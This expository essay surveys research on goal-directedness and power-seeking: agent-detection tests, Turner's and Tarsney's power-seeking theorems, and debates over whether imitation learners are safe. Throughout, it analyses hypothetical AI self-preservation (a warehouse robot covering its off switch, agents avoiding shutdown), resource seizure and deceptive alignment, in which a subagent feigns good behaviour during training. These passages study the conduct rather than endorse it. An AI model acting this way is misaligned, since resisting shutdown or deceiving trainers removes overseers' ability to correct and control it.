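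Shah accepts that a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually be goal-directed, and that people might choose to build goal-directed systems. He denies only that one can infer a goal from intelligence or consistency alone. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against him that coherence arguments do create some pressure towards goal-directedness. Even if she is right, that pressure acts on systems that can notice and correct their inconsistencies, which a table cannot do.

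### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the idea of a rule change into a formal test. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set different ones if it knew its customers would react differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

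The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. The experimenter then reverses the probabilities for the cheese and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left. It should also switch if the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do equally well at the start, but it would keep turning right after either change.

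To run the same experiment in the warehouse, we lower p from 0.5 to 0.1 and give the new value to both the planner and the table copied from its behaviour. The planner stops covering the switch, because leaving it alone now yields an average of 9.5 parcels per shift, against 9 for covering it. No entry in the table depends on p, so the copy keeps covering the switch and averages half a parcel less per shift than the planner.

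The result depends on whether the test includes the process that made the system. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would keep operating it as before, making the room colder and colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat passes the test only when its designers are included. Similarly, most systems trained by reinforcement learning pass only when their training is included, because their policies stop changing before people use them. The table applies this to the warehouse.

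| System | At p = 0.1, as it stands | At p = 0.1, if its makers train it again |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Leaves the switch alone | No retraining needed |
| Table copied from the planner | Goes on covering it | Stops, if the new recordings show the planner at p = 0.1 |
| Reactive robot trained by reinforcement | Goes on covering it | Stops, if it sometimes leaves the switch alone in practice and scores better |
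| Imitator of human workers | Leaves it alone, as it did at p = 0.5 | Changes only if the workers do |

Kenton and colleagues argue that much of the goal-directedness of simple systems comes from the process that created them, so a safety analysis should often include that process. One of their examples is a recommender system that chooses content to maximize predicted clicks. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe because the system works with a model of the user, not the actual user. But if the developers fit the model to records of past clicks, any change in how people's opinions respond to the content will change the model, and then the recommendations. The whole system therefore adapts to its own influence on people, even if the part that picks the next video does not account for that influence.

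The test can also show whether a system values survival only as a means. Kenton and colleagues note that if an experimenter breaks the link between an intermediate result and the final goal, a decision-maker stops responding to changes in the intermediate result. In the warehouse, the manager could promise an equally good replacement whose deliveries would count towards the same total. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth ten parcels whatever p is, so the planner should ignore p and never cover the switch. A robot that valued staying in operation for its own sake would still be more inclined to cover the switch when p was high.

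A system that fails may still have a goal. The planner will also keep covering the switch if it gets no information that p has fallen. The result also depends on which parts of the system are examined. In some reinforcement-learning systems, one component, the critic, estimates how good each action is, and another, the actor, follows those estimates. When actions start to have different effects, the actor responds only because the critic's estimates change. Someone who examined only the actor could easily conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world, although the actor and critic together are.

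### A table large enough to pass

A table can pass the test if its author thought of the change in advance. The robot's table could have 101 rows, one for each value of p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and list the planner's choice in each. The robot would then leave the switch alone at p = 0.1 and cover it at p = 0.5. Telling it apart from the planner would require changing something other than p. If a stiffer switch cover took as long to fit as three deliveries, covering the switch would be worth only 7 parcels. At p = 0.5 the planner would leave the switch alone, since that is worth 7.5, but the robot with the table would still cover it. The author could add rows for this change, but would have to add more for the next one.

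In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block takes this process to its limit by imagining a machine that holds conversations. A large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, perhaps basing the machine's side on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers.

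Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every possible circumstance and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent. A similar argument applies to goals, and if it is right, no purely behavioural test, including the one in *Discovering Agents*, can completely rule out that a system is a sufficiently large table.

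One objection is that, by the same reasoning, no machine that people build would be intelligent. Block replies that engineers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and the solutions it reached would be its own. But if the conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of that pun. By this standard, the warehouse planner reaches its own solution when it covers a new switch by the door, since nobody wrote that answer down for it.

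Another objection is that nobody could ever build the machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 possibilities, so the machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, which is reasonable for a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

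A table can cover the warehouse switch at 101 values of p, but no table is large enough to cover every combination of new switches, different supervisors and altered rules that the robot might meet. So if a real system responds well in tests to a wide range of changes that its makers didn't anticipate, the most likely explanation is that it is working out at least some of the responses. Responding well to a few predictable changes is much weaker evidence of this.

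### The Morris worm

Simple programs can still take resources and do a lot of harm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, from a computer at MIT. It got into other machines by exploiting flaws in an email program and a program for looking up users, by using a feature that let trusted computers connect without passwords, and by guessing passwords. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. It didn't destroy files, but it made many machines unusable by running so many copies of itself on them.

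Morris did the predicting, not the worm, and the appeal court that upheld his conviction in 1991 described how. To avoid clogging machines, the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris realised that programmers could keep the worm out by making their computers always report that they had one, so he had it install another copy every seventh time it received that response. The worm was therefore prepared for a defence that nobody had tried yet. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check, and the extra copies caused most of the trouble.

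The worm also didn't resist being switched off. Shutting down a computer removed it, and Morris was counting on this to stop copies from building up, since people typically shut their machines down every week or two. But neighbouring machines soon reinfected a computer after it restarted. The worm was hard to get rid of because there were so many copies.

Within about a day, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Purdue University were circulating ways to stop the worm. Morris and a friend also sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Once administrators had closed the routes the worm used, it could only keep trying them. Morris would have had to find another flaw and write a second version himself to get past the new defences.

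## Theorems about optimal behaviour and what a copy inherits

The philosophical argument relies on intuition about what most goals would favour. Several researchers have tried to replace that intuition with proof. Their theorems describe the best possible behaviour in a simplified world, regardless of what kind of machine produces it, so they apply to imitators and reactive systems differently from the philosophical argument.

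### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, an agent chooses an action in each region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. For example, it might need fuel to act in a distant region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region.

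A strategy lists the agent's actions and how it shares out its resources. It is feasible if the agent always has what it needs for the next action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then define the agent A as the feasible strategy with the highest total score U:

A = argmax over feasible strategies of U(final state)

This definition doesn't mention a world model, a search or a training process. The agent simply does whatever works best.

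Now suppose the agent gets the same score in one region whatever happens there, and can take actions there that eventually return the resources they use, as solar panels return the energy used to make them. If the resources it gains would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A strategy that takes none does worse elsewhere and no better in the region, so it cannot be optimal.

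An agent that cares slightly about the region can still take resources from it. If changing the region could lower the agent's score by at most 5 points, and using the region's resources elsewhere would raise it by more than 5, the agent takes some of them. The theorem doesn't show that it takes all of them.

In the paper's Bit Universe example, the agent does take almost everything. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It scores points for each 1, and a 1 is worth more in some regions than in others.

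Suppose an agent's world has two regions with three cells each. The agent's home region contains 0 0 0, and each 1 there is worth one point. The other region, a village, contains 1 1 0 and is worth nothing to the agent. If the agent leaves the village alone, it has to burn one of its own cells to change another, and it ends up with one point. If it burns all three cells in the village, leaving X X X, it has enough energy to turn its home region into 1 1 1 and score three points, so burning the village is the best strategy.

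If each 1 in the village were worth 0.4 points, the agent would still burn everything there. Its best alternative would be to keep the village's two 1s, burn the village's 0 and one cell at home, and use the energy to make two 1s at home. This would score 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get by burning everything in the village. If each 1 in the village were worth 0.6, the alternative would score 3.2 and the agent would choose it. It would still burn the village's 0, even if the villagers valued it.

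Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that plentiful resources beyond Earth would not be enough to make a powerful AI system leave people alone. The agent could take those resources and Earth's too, so it would leave Earth's alone only if taking them would use up more resources than it gained. Similarly, the agent trades with people only while trade brings it more than force would.

They concede that no realistic system can find the best strategy in a complicated world. They expect a sufficiently powerful system that approximates this kind of maximisation to strip the same regions if it can figure out how, but their model can't show when a particular limited system would start to do so. Self-preservation is also awkward to represent in the model because the agent exists outside the regions. To represent the agent's death, the modeller has to add a special rule, such as one that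 makes its actions have no effect once a certain region enters a certain state.

### One ending or three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask how many reward functions make a particular action optimal. Their environments are Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, actions that move the agent between states with known probabilities, and a reward function that assigns a reward to each state.

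Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a fork. The left path leads to a bay where a technician switches it off for good. The right path leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any one of them forever. We ignore any reward it collects on the way, so there are four possible endings. If we draw a reward for each ending independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The optimal policy therefore goes right with probability 3/4, even though the reward for shutdown is drawn in the same way as the others.

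We can get the same result without a probability distribution. Take any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the endings. Being off gets the highest reward in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so going right is optimal in those 18. Whenever going left is best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for any room makes going right best.

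Turner and colleagues apply this swapping argument to much larger environments. In one Pac-Man position, the player dies immediately if it goes left but can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes if it goes elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score. The result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

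The theorems apply only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning a set of options that matches it once we relabel the states. Having more options is not enough. For example, suppose going left leads to one ending for certain, while going right offers two gambles between two other endings, with odds of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, going left is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the endings, although going right offers more choices.

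The paper also defines the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. V* is the expected total discounted reward from following an optimal policy for R, starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average reward per step.

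If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 because the robot can only get that state's reward. The corridor has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three random rewards.

It is not true by definition that optimal policies favour power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment where one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3. Power measures how much the agent could get on average, while the probability depends only on how often each move is best. A move that is seldom best, but is much better when it is, can therefore lead to more power.

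### Can power predict a choice?

Tarsney studies the same problem without assuming that an agent collects rewards step by step. His agents choose between positions, each of which lets them bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). They maximise expected utility, but we know nothing about which outcomes they prefer. He represents this ignorance by assuming that a utility function remains equally likely if the utilities of any outcomes are swapped, and by ruling out no goals except complete indifference.

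He then compares four ways in which position A might give an agent more power than position B.

| What A offers compared with B | How often an agent with unknown goals chooses A |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that B offers, and more | More often than B |
| Every lottery that B offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of everything B offers, and more | At least as often as B |
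| A relabelled copy of everything B offers, with room to improve in every direction | More often than B |

Survival fits the top row if a living agent could always get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Money and energy come close to the next row, since they can improve an agent's chances of getting almost anything it wants. An agent would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome for that kind of advantage. But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so Tarsney expects them to fit either row rarely, if ever.

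He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In position B, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers A, where it can rule out the bad outcome, to B, where it would still have a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers B, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. To know which position most agents would choose, we would need to know whether easily satisfied agents are more common than demanding ones, and we cannot infer that from our ignorance about their goals.

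Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. Convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world where many others hold power and trying to get more is risky.

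Gaining power doesn't always take it away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power causes conflict when people want different things and won't defer to each other. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers other agents.

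### Rewards that engineers would choose

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume too little about the people who design AI systems. Counting the 24 arrangements of rewards at the fork gives each the same weight, but engineers would not choose between them at random. If they wanted the robot to go to the bay at the end of its shift, they would try to make that the most rewarding option. Thorstad says that the theorems show, at most, that designers need to use some judgement. They do not show whether designers will find it difficult to choose the right reward.

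Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The figure of 3/4 is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how a reward was chosen, but a poor estimate for a particular robot whose designers tested its response to shutdown.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that only a few subgoals are convergent if we assume little about the designers: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Avoiding shutdown is closely related to keeping options open. Disempowering humanity is a much larger step, and Thorstad's 2026 paper focuses on that gap.

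He also objects that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning. He calls this the "wise fool problem". Psychologists generally think such models capture only a small part of human thought. This objection is weaker than the one about designers, because an optimal policy can come from any kind of thinking, however sophisticated.

 

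### Procedures that do not optimise

Turner later concluded that his results depend on retargetability rather than optimality. A procedure is retargetable if changing which outcomes score highly changes its choices to match.

At the same fork, with rewards of 10, 7, 3 and 1, a satisficing robot picks at random from all the endings that score at least 5. These are always the two endings worth 10 and 7. Being off is one of them in half of the 24 arrangements, and the robot then picks it half the time, so it goes right three times out of four, as often as the optimal robot. Even a robot that always chose the lowest score would go right in 18 of the 24 arrangements.

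Turner proved results of this kind for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the options, provided the larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one. There are more ways to choose an ending from the larger set.

Choosing actions at random is different from choosing outcomes at random. If Pac-Man moves at random, a ghost soon catches him, but if he picks a distant ending at random and can reach it, he has to survive long enough to get there. The theorems therefore don't give a reason to expect power-seeking from a reactive system that acts without aiming at an outcome.

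Training can steer a system towards certain outcomes even if the system does not steer itself. Turner extended his results to training algorithms for which swapping the rewards of two outcomes also swaps how often the trained policies reach them. For most rewards, these algorithms tend to produce policies that reach the larger set of outcomes. Researchers can check whether an algorithm meets the swapping condition by using it to train systems on many different rewards in a simulation.

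He illustrated the idea with agents rewarded for reaching particular places in the video game Minecraft. He expected poorly trained agents to wander near the start, whatever their destination. Better-trained ones would often learn the same useful steps, such as taming a horse or travelling through the Nether, where moving one block is equivalent to moving eight in the ordinary world. He did not expect the reinforcement-learning methods of the time to produce systems that sought power in the real world, because the systems would never encounter situations in training where they could gain it.

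Turner names imitation learning as a way to escape these results. If we raise the reward for being off from 1 to 10, an imitator behaves as before, because its training doesn't use the reward. We could redirect it by giving it a different demonstrator, but then its behaviour depends on which demonstrators people choose to record, and we can't learn that by counting arrangements of rewards.

### The same policy stored in a table

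The original theorems apply to some copies, because they constrain which action an optimal policy takes in each state, however a system arrives at that action. Suppose engineers draw random rewards for 1,000 robots, work out the optimal policy at the fork for each, and store it in the robot as a table. About 750 of the robots will go right, although none of them plans. The theorem explains why so many go right, but the engineers compared the endings when they computed the tables.

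An imitator can inherit power-seeking from whatever it copies. A faithful copy of one of those 750 robots also goes right. If the imitator instead copies a worker who always takes the left path at the end of a shift, it goes left, and the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise.

Shah showed that any behaviour, including the worker's, maximises some utility function. This doesn't show that Turner's theorems apply to the worker, because Shah's construction scores whole histories of what an agent does, while the theorems are about rewards assigned to states. Turner has said he shares the intuition that utility functions chosen at random over whole histories might not lead to convergence.

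Defining "planner" broadly enough to include anything that behaves like one, including the tables, would hide the difference between Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs that appeared when the rules changed.

### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

In an online discussion with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that optimal policies are a misguided way to think about real agents, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. He gave the example of humans whose goal is to have as many descendants as possible. Under an optimal policy, they would probably be born already knowing vast amounts of information, so the policy wouldn't help us understand how actual people behave.

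Ngo called an optimal table "a cheat sheet" that resembles skill only in very simple cases. He considered reasoning from such a table a mistake, like Ned Block's use of the conversation machine to draw conclusions about intelligence.

Turner replied that simplified models are a sensible place to start. A physicist, for example, might treat a cow as a sphere and then ask which differences from a real cow matter. Ngo answered that this cow had infinite weight, so what looked like the cow rolling down the hill was really the hill falling into the cow.

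Turner also suggested how the theorems might apply to limited agents. People can see, without working out an optimal policy, that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent is not shut down, and a superintelligent system should be able to see this too. Ngo objected that the goals a system learns may be very different from the rewards used to train it. Neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to pursue results, in which case they could do well on almost any reward without developing convergent goals.

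Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been right, and that failing to listen to him was "a serious error" that had made Turner's work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems showed something interesting about systems that plan using an internal utility function and their own model of the world, but not about optimal policies for a reward.

This brings the theorems much closer to the philosophical argument. Turner's suggestion about limited agents only works if the agent can recognise what it would lose by being shut down. That requires a world model, which some other theorems suggest sufficiently competent agents must have. The result about stored tables is still true, but its practical importance depends on how closely a real system can reproduce an optimal policy or the behaviour of a power-seeking demonstrator.

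### How closely an imitator follows its demonstrator

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a copy that chooses a different action from its demonstrator with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If the loss at each step of a task is at most 1, the copy's total loss over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as εT².

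The square appears because one mistake can lead to many more. A robot that takes a wrong turn may end up somewhere the demonstrator never went. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the robot may keep making mistakes for the rest of the task. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected extra cost could be as high as 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps. If the robot recovered immediately after each mistake, it would be at most 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

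Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra gave a more optimistic analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied copies trained with logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the copy uses one rule throughout the task, the reward it loses need only grow in proportion to the task's length, T. If the total reward for the task also has a fixed limit, the lost reward need not grow with T.

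This is consistent with the earlier bound, which assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster et al. instead assume a fixed number of recordings. Longer recordings contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. An imitator with good recordings may therefore copy them faithfully over a long task, including any power-seeking they contain.

But both results measure total reward or cost, which can hide rare behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator covers its off switch in one shift out of a thousand. A copy that never covers the switch, or one that covers it twice as often, would score almost the same on average. A small average loss therefore doesn't show whether the copy has inherited the habit.

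The bounds also assume that the copy works in the same environment as the demonstrator, so they don't apply if someone adds a new switch by the door. An imitator may well do something strange when it encounters the switch. But none of these theorems gives a reason to expect its mistakes to favour staying on, unless the imitator has learned to compare the possible endings for itself.

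## The dispute over machines that imitate people

Some researchers expect that a very good imitator of people would learn to compare possible outcomes for itself, because people do, and would then start to pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such a system would be unlikely to cause human extinction. Their claim covers only imitators of people. Both worked on the planner in the sealed room, and they still regard capable long-term planners as a serious danger.

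The core argument is that a system that took total control over humanity and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would let everyone die. Such a system would be easy to tell apart from a person. Training an imitator means reducing such differences, and in an advanced imitator the training has worked well. Cohen and Hutter therefore think anyone who predicts a catastrophe has the burden of showing exactly where training would go wrong.

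They answer six attempts to do so, each of which they named. The Attention Director Argument and the Rational Subroutine Argument come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. The Cartesian Demon Argument comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the Simplicity of Optimality Argument from the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, and the Character Destiny Argument from the essayist Gwern Branwen. The Deceptive Alignment Argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and others. Christiano thinks only that his argument may be correct, and Branwen thinks his scenario is just plausible enough to discuss.

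According to the Attention Director Argument, a good predictor has to choose what to think about, and whatever makes this choice could decide to take over the world to make the predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter reply that these choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest account of the choices' effects therefore includes only that calculation, which leaves no reason to look for effects outside the computer.

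In the Cartesian Demon Argument, a predictor gives significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data. Under this hypothesis, these beings would insert a well-timed error to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come from a world in that range and leave out the beings.

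In the Character Destiny Argument, a model comes to believe that it is the AI in a story about an AI takeover, and acts out the rest of the story. A human author can describe a takeover but does not know how to carry one out, so a model imitating the author would lack that knowledge too. It might still copy a threat from a story.

### A planner inside the imitator

The Rational Subroutine Argument starts from a January 2023 tweet by Yudkowsky. He wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions will achieve a goal) must contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter's version adds that the part doing this reasoning discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and takes control. In the tweet, Yudkowsky claimed only that the ability exists, which Cohen and Hutter do not deny.

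They reply that people plan fairly well but a bit lazily. To predict a person, an imitator needs to reproduce that kind of planning, and does not need a planner that would seize every resource it could reach.

Their other reply separates making a plan from carrying it out. A planning subroutine, a part of a program that makes plans, needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the goal is to get some computers manufactured, and the possible actions are keystrokes that send emails and use a bank account. The subroutine works out which keys to press. This changes only some values in a computer's memory, and no factory gets an order until something else sends the emails.

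The subroutine could carry out its own plan if its possible actions were to write values into that same memory, because finishing the calculation would then be the action. But an imitator needs the subroutine only to reproduce human reasoning, and humans do not act by writing into the imitator's memory.

This reply refutes the idea that a planning ability must take over the system that contains it, but it does not show that plans stay inside the machine. If the imitator predicts that a worker would cover the switch to finish her deliveries, the robot covers the switch, though the robot is no more ambitious than she is. The reply also treats a network as a set of separate parts with clear inputs. A trained network does not come with its parts and inputs labeled, so Cohen and Hutter are relying on training to keep stray plans out of the output. This is reasonable to expect, because stray plans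 would make the imitation worse, but it is not logically guaranteed.

### Human planning and optimal planning

Krueger's short post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible system that favours simple explanations, and learns to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process behind them, which involves planning. The system probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might end up with a different planning process that has instrumental goals and is dangerous. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without a limit.

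Suppose an imitator is trained on recordings of a warehouse worker who cares only about parcels delivered before her shift ends at six. If nothing she does in the recordings could affect the next day, the recordings are equally consistent with a planner that cares about every future shift. That planner may be simpler to describe, because the description can leave out the six o'clock cutoff. If the imitator learned that planner, it would have a reason to stay in operation overnight, which the worker never had.

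In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, the imitator learns to pursue a goal optimally because "accomplish X" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would", and the optimal way usually involves taking control of humanity. They answer that a good predictor has to fit all its data, and no human has ever pursued goals optimally. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good. If every recorded action in a few situations happened to be optimal, the imitator would need a clumsy rule to plan perfectly in those situations and act like a person everywhere else. An advanced learning algorithm would probably make any small change to the imitator's rule that fit the data better.

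The reply works well against an imitator that plans to take over the world, but it works against the worker's imitator only if the recordings contain the right evidence. If she sometimes had the chance to charge a trolley for the next morning and never did, the two planners predict different things, and training will favour the one that gives no weight to anything after six. If she never had such a chance, training cannot separate them, however good the learning method is. Krueger listed the possibility that mistakes in imitating a person are relatively harmless, suggested that developers could restrict the system to models that do not plan, and said he was very unsure how significant the problem was.

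### An agent that pretends to imitate

The Deceptive Alignment Argument concerns an imitator whose good behaviour in training is a strategy. A neural network is a program controlled by many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In imitation learning, each training step presents the network with a recorded situation and adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the recorded action a higher probability.

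As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, the network comes to contain a planner with its own goal, which they call a subagent. The subagent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its later outputs will affect the world. It therefore imitates people well during training, to keep its parameters the same, and pursues its own goal afterward. Both the subagent and an honest imitator match the recordings, so the recordings cannot be used to tell them apart. *Risks from Learned Optimization* claims only that something like this might happen, and Cohen and Hutter say that its examples all involve reinforcement learning.

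Their first objection concerns the subagent's beliefs. During training, the subagent never observes its outputs changing anything outside the network. It can do its job while treating each calculation as a complete world that ends with the calculation. To have goals about its parameters, a subagent must identify itself with a program that persists from one training step to the next, and predicting people does not require this.

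They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. Some other part of the network must already work out what a human would do, so the subagent's only useful contribution is to approve the result. A part that always approves would do this just as well and free parameters for improving the imitation. The subagent also couldn't steer the adjustments, since it can only approve the imitation or spoil it. They compare the subagent's decline to what happens in a network that has learned to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its trainers stop using recordings, its ability to recognise artists decays as the same parameters become more specialised for pictures.

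Cohen and Hutter do not regard this argument as conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It also assumes that the subagent does not improve the predictions. A predictor with limited computing power has to choose what to store and what to compute, and one that chooses by expected results might do better than one that follows fixed rules. Training would then favor keeping some kind of planner, though not one with goals in the outside world.

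The objection about beliefs is weaker for language models than for a robot that has seen only parcels, because the models' training text includes explanations of how developers train and release such models. A network can learn this information without applying it to itself, but developers then train chatbots to answer as AI systems, which makes that connection easier. So the reply shows that the argument does not make deception likely in a pure imitator, though deception remains possible. The reply applies much less to a system that has also been trained for results.

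### Predicting a person and being one

The core argument depends on the assumption that better training makes an imitator more like a person. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky denies that better training makes the thinking of GPTs, which are language models such as GPT-4, more human. He argues that predicting everything people write is harder than being a person.

One of its examples is an internet list that gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right has to find them from the product. Similarly, researchers run an experiment to learn the results they report in a paper, but the model has to predict those results without running it. A person can spend an hour writing a rap verse that the model has to predict word by word. Someone asked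 for nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, while the model has to guess which words they will say.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes making mistakes from predicting them. An actress who can predict your errors can imitate them without being as error-prone as you are. This partly supports Cohen and Hutter, since her performance is still only as clever as you are. But it also means that a system can use much greater than human ability to choose human-level answers, and training for some other purpose might draw on that ability.

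The post drew much criticism. One reviewer thought that it argued for a bold claim about what GPTs are but supported only a modest claim about the task they are trained on. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. The post also rejects the word "simulator". One defence of the word quotes the writer janus, who uses it for a model that learns to predict text and can then produce it by repeatedly sampling from its own predictions. In this usage, the same network can be a predictor during training and an imitator when it is used.

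A task's difficulty in principle is also a poor guide to what a real model learns from it. If a player of rock, paper, scissors saw the opponent's move in advance, but in an unbreakable code, perfect play would require extraordinary codebreaking. A program that wins only a third of its games, as it would by guessing, has not learned to break codes at all.

One could test where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict how a news story will end, first directly and then by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the ending. If the written reasoning gives better predictions, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. A model that copies those steps is likely to copy human habits and limits too, so the core argument fits that kind of model best.

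### Money, copies and loops

Even if the core argument is sound, it applies only to extinction. Almost no one would cause extinction, so a system that did would be imitating people very badly. But some people commit fraud or seize countries, and people also seek money, promotion and influence over others. An imitator trained on them should be expected to do these things about as often as they would in the same situations.

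The premise that no human has ever controlled humanity may be true because people don't want that much power or because nobody has been able to get it. If inability is the main reason, the historical record is poor evidence of what a person, or a faithful imitation of one, would do with the opportunity. Most people might still refuse, and an imitator would copy their reluctance. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of the same idea, raises the related worry that humans, and therefore imitations of them, are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

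The number and speed of the copies also matter. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an imitated office worker, each 50 times as fast as the original. In one day they do 50,000 days of work, or about 137 years' worth. Each email could be just what the worker would have written, but no one person has ever done that much work, so the group as a whole has no human demonstrator to resemble. Organisations of ordinary people can do things that none of their members could do alone.

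People can easily remove the separation between planning and acting, and developers already do so when they build language agents. If the program around the imitator follows each suggestion, the result resembles a person with an assistant. It no longer does if the program has the imitator generate many plans and picks the best.

Suppose an imitator of warehouse workers suggests covering the switch in one plan out of 1,000. The program samples 5,000 plans from the imitator and uses a forecast to choose the one that should deliver the most parcels. The chance that at least one plan involves covering the switch is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. At p = 0.5, that plan has the best forecast, so the program chooses it. The imitator still copies the workers accurately, but the whole system is a planner, so the convergence argument applies to it directly.

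Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitation learners less strictly than long-term planners, so that heavy regulation of the safer systems does not delay rules for the dangerous ones. The example suggests that regulators would have to examine the whole system to apply this distinction, including the program that calls the imitator.

### Rewarding an imitator

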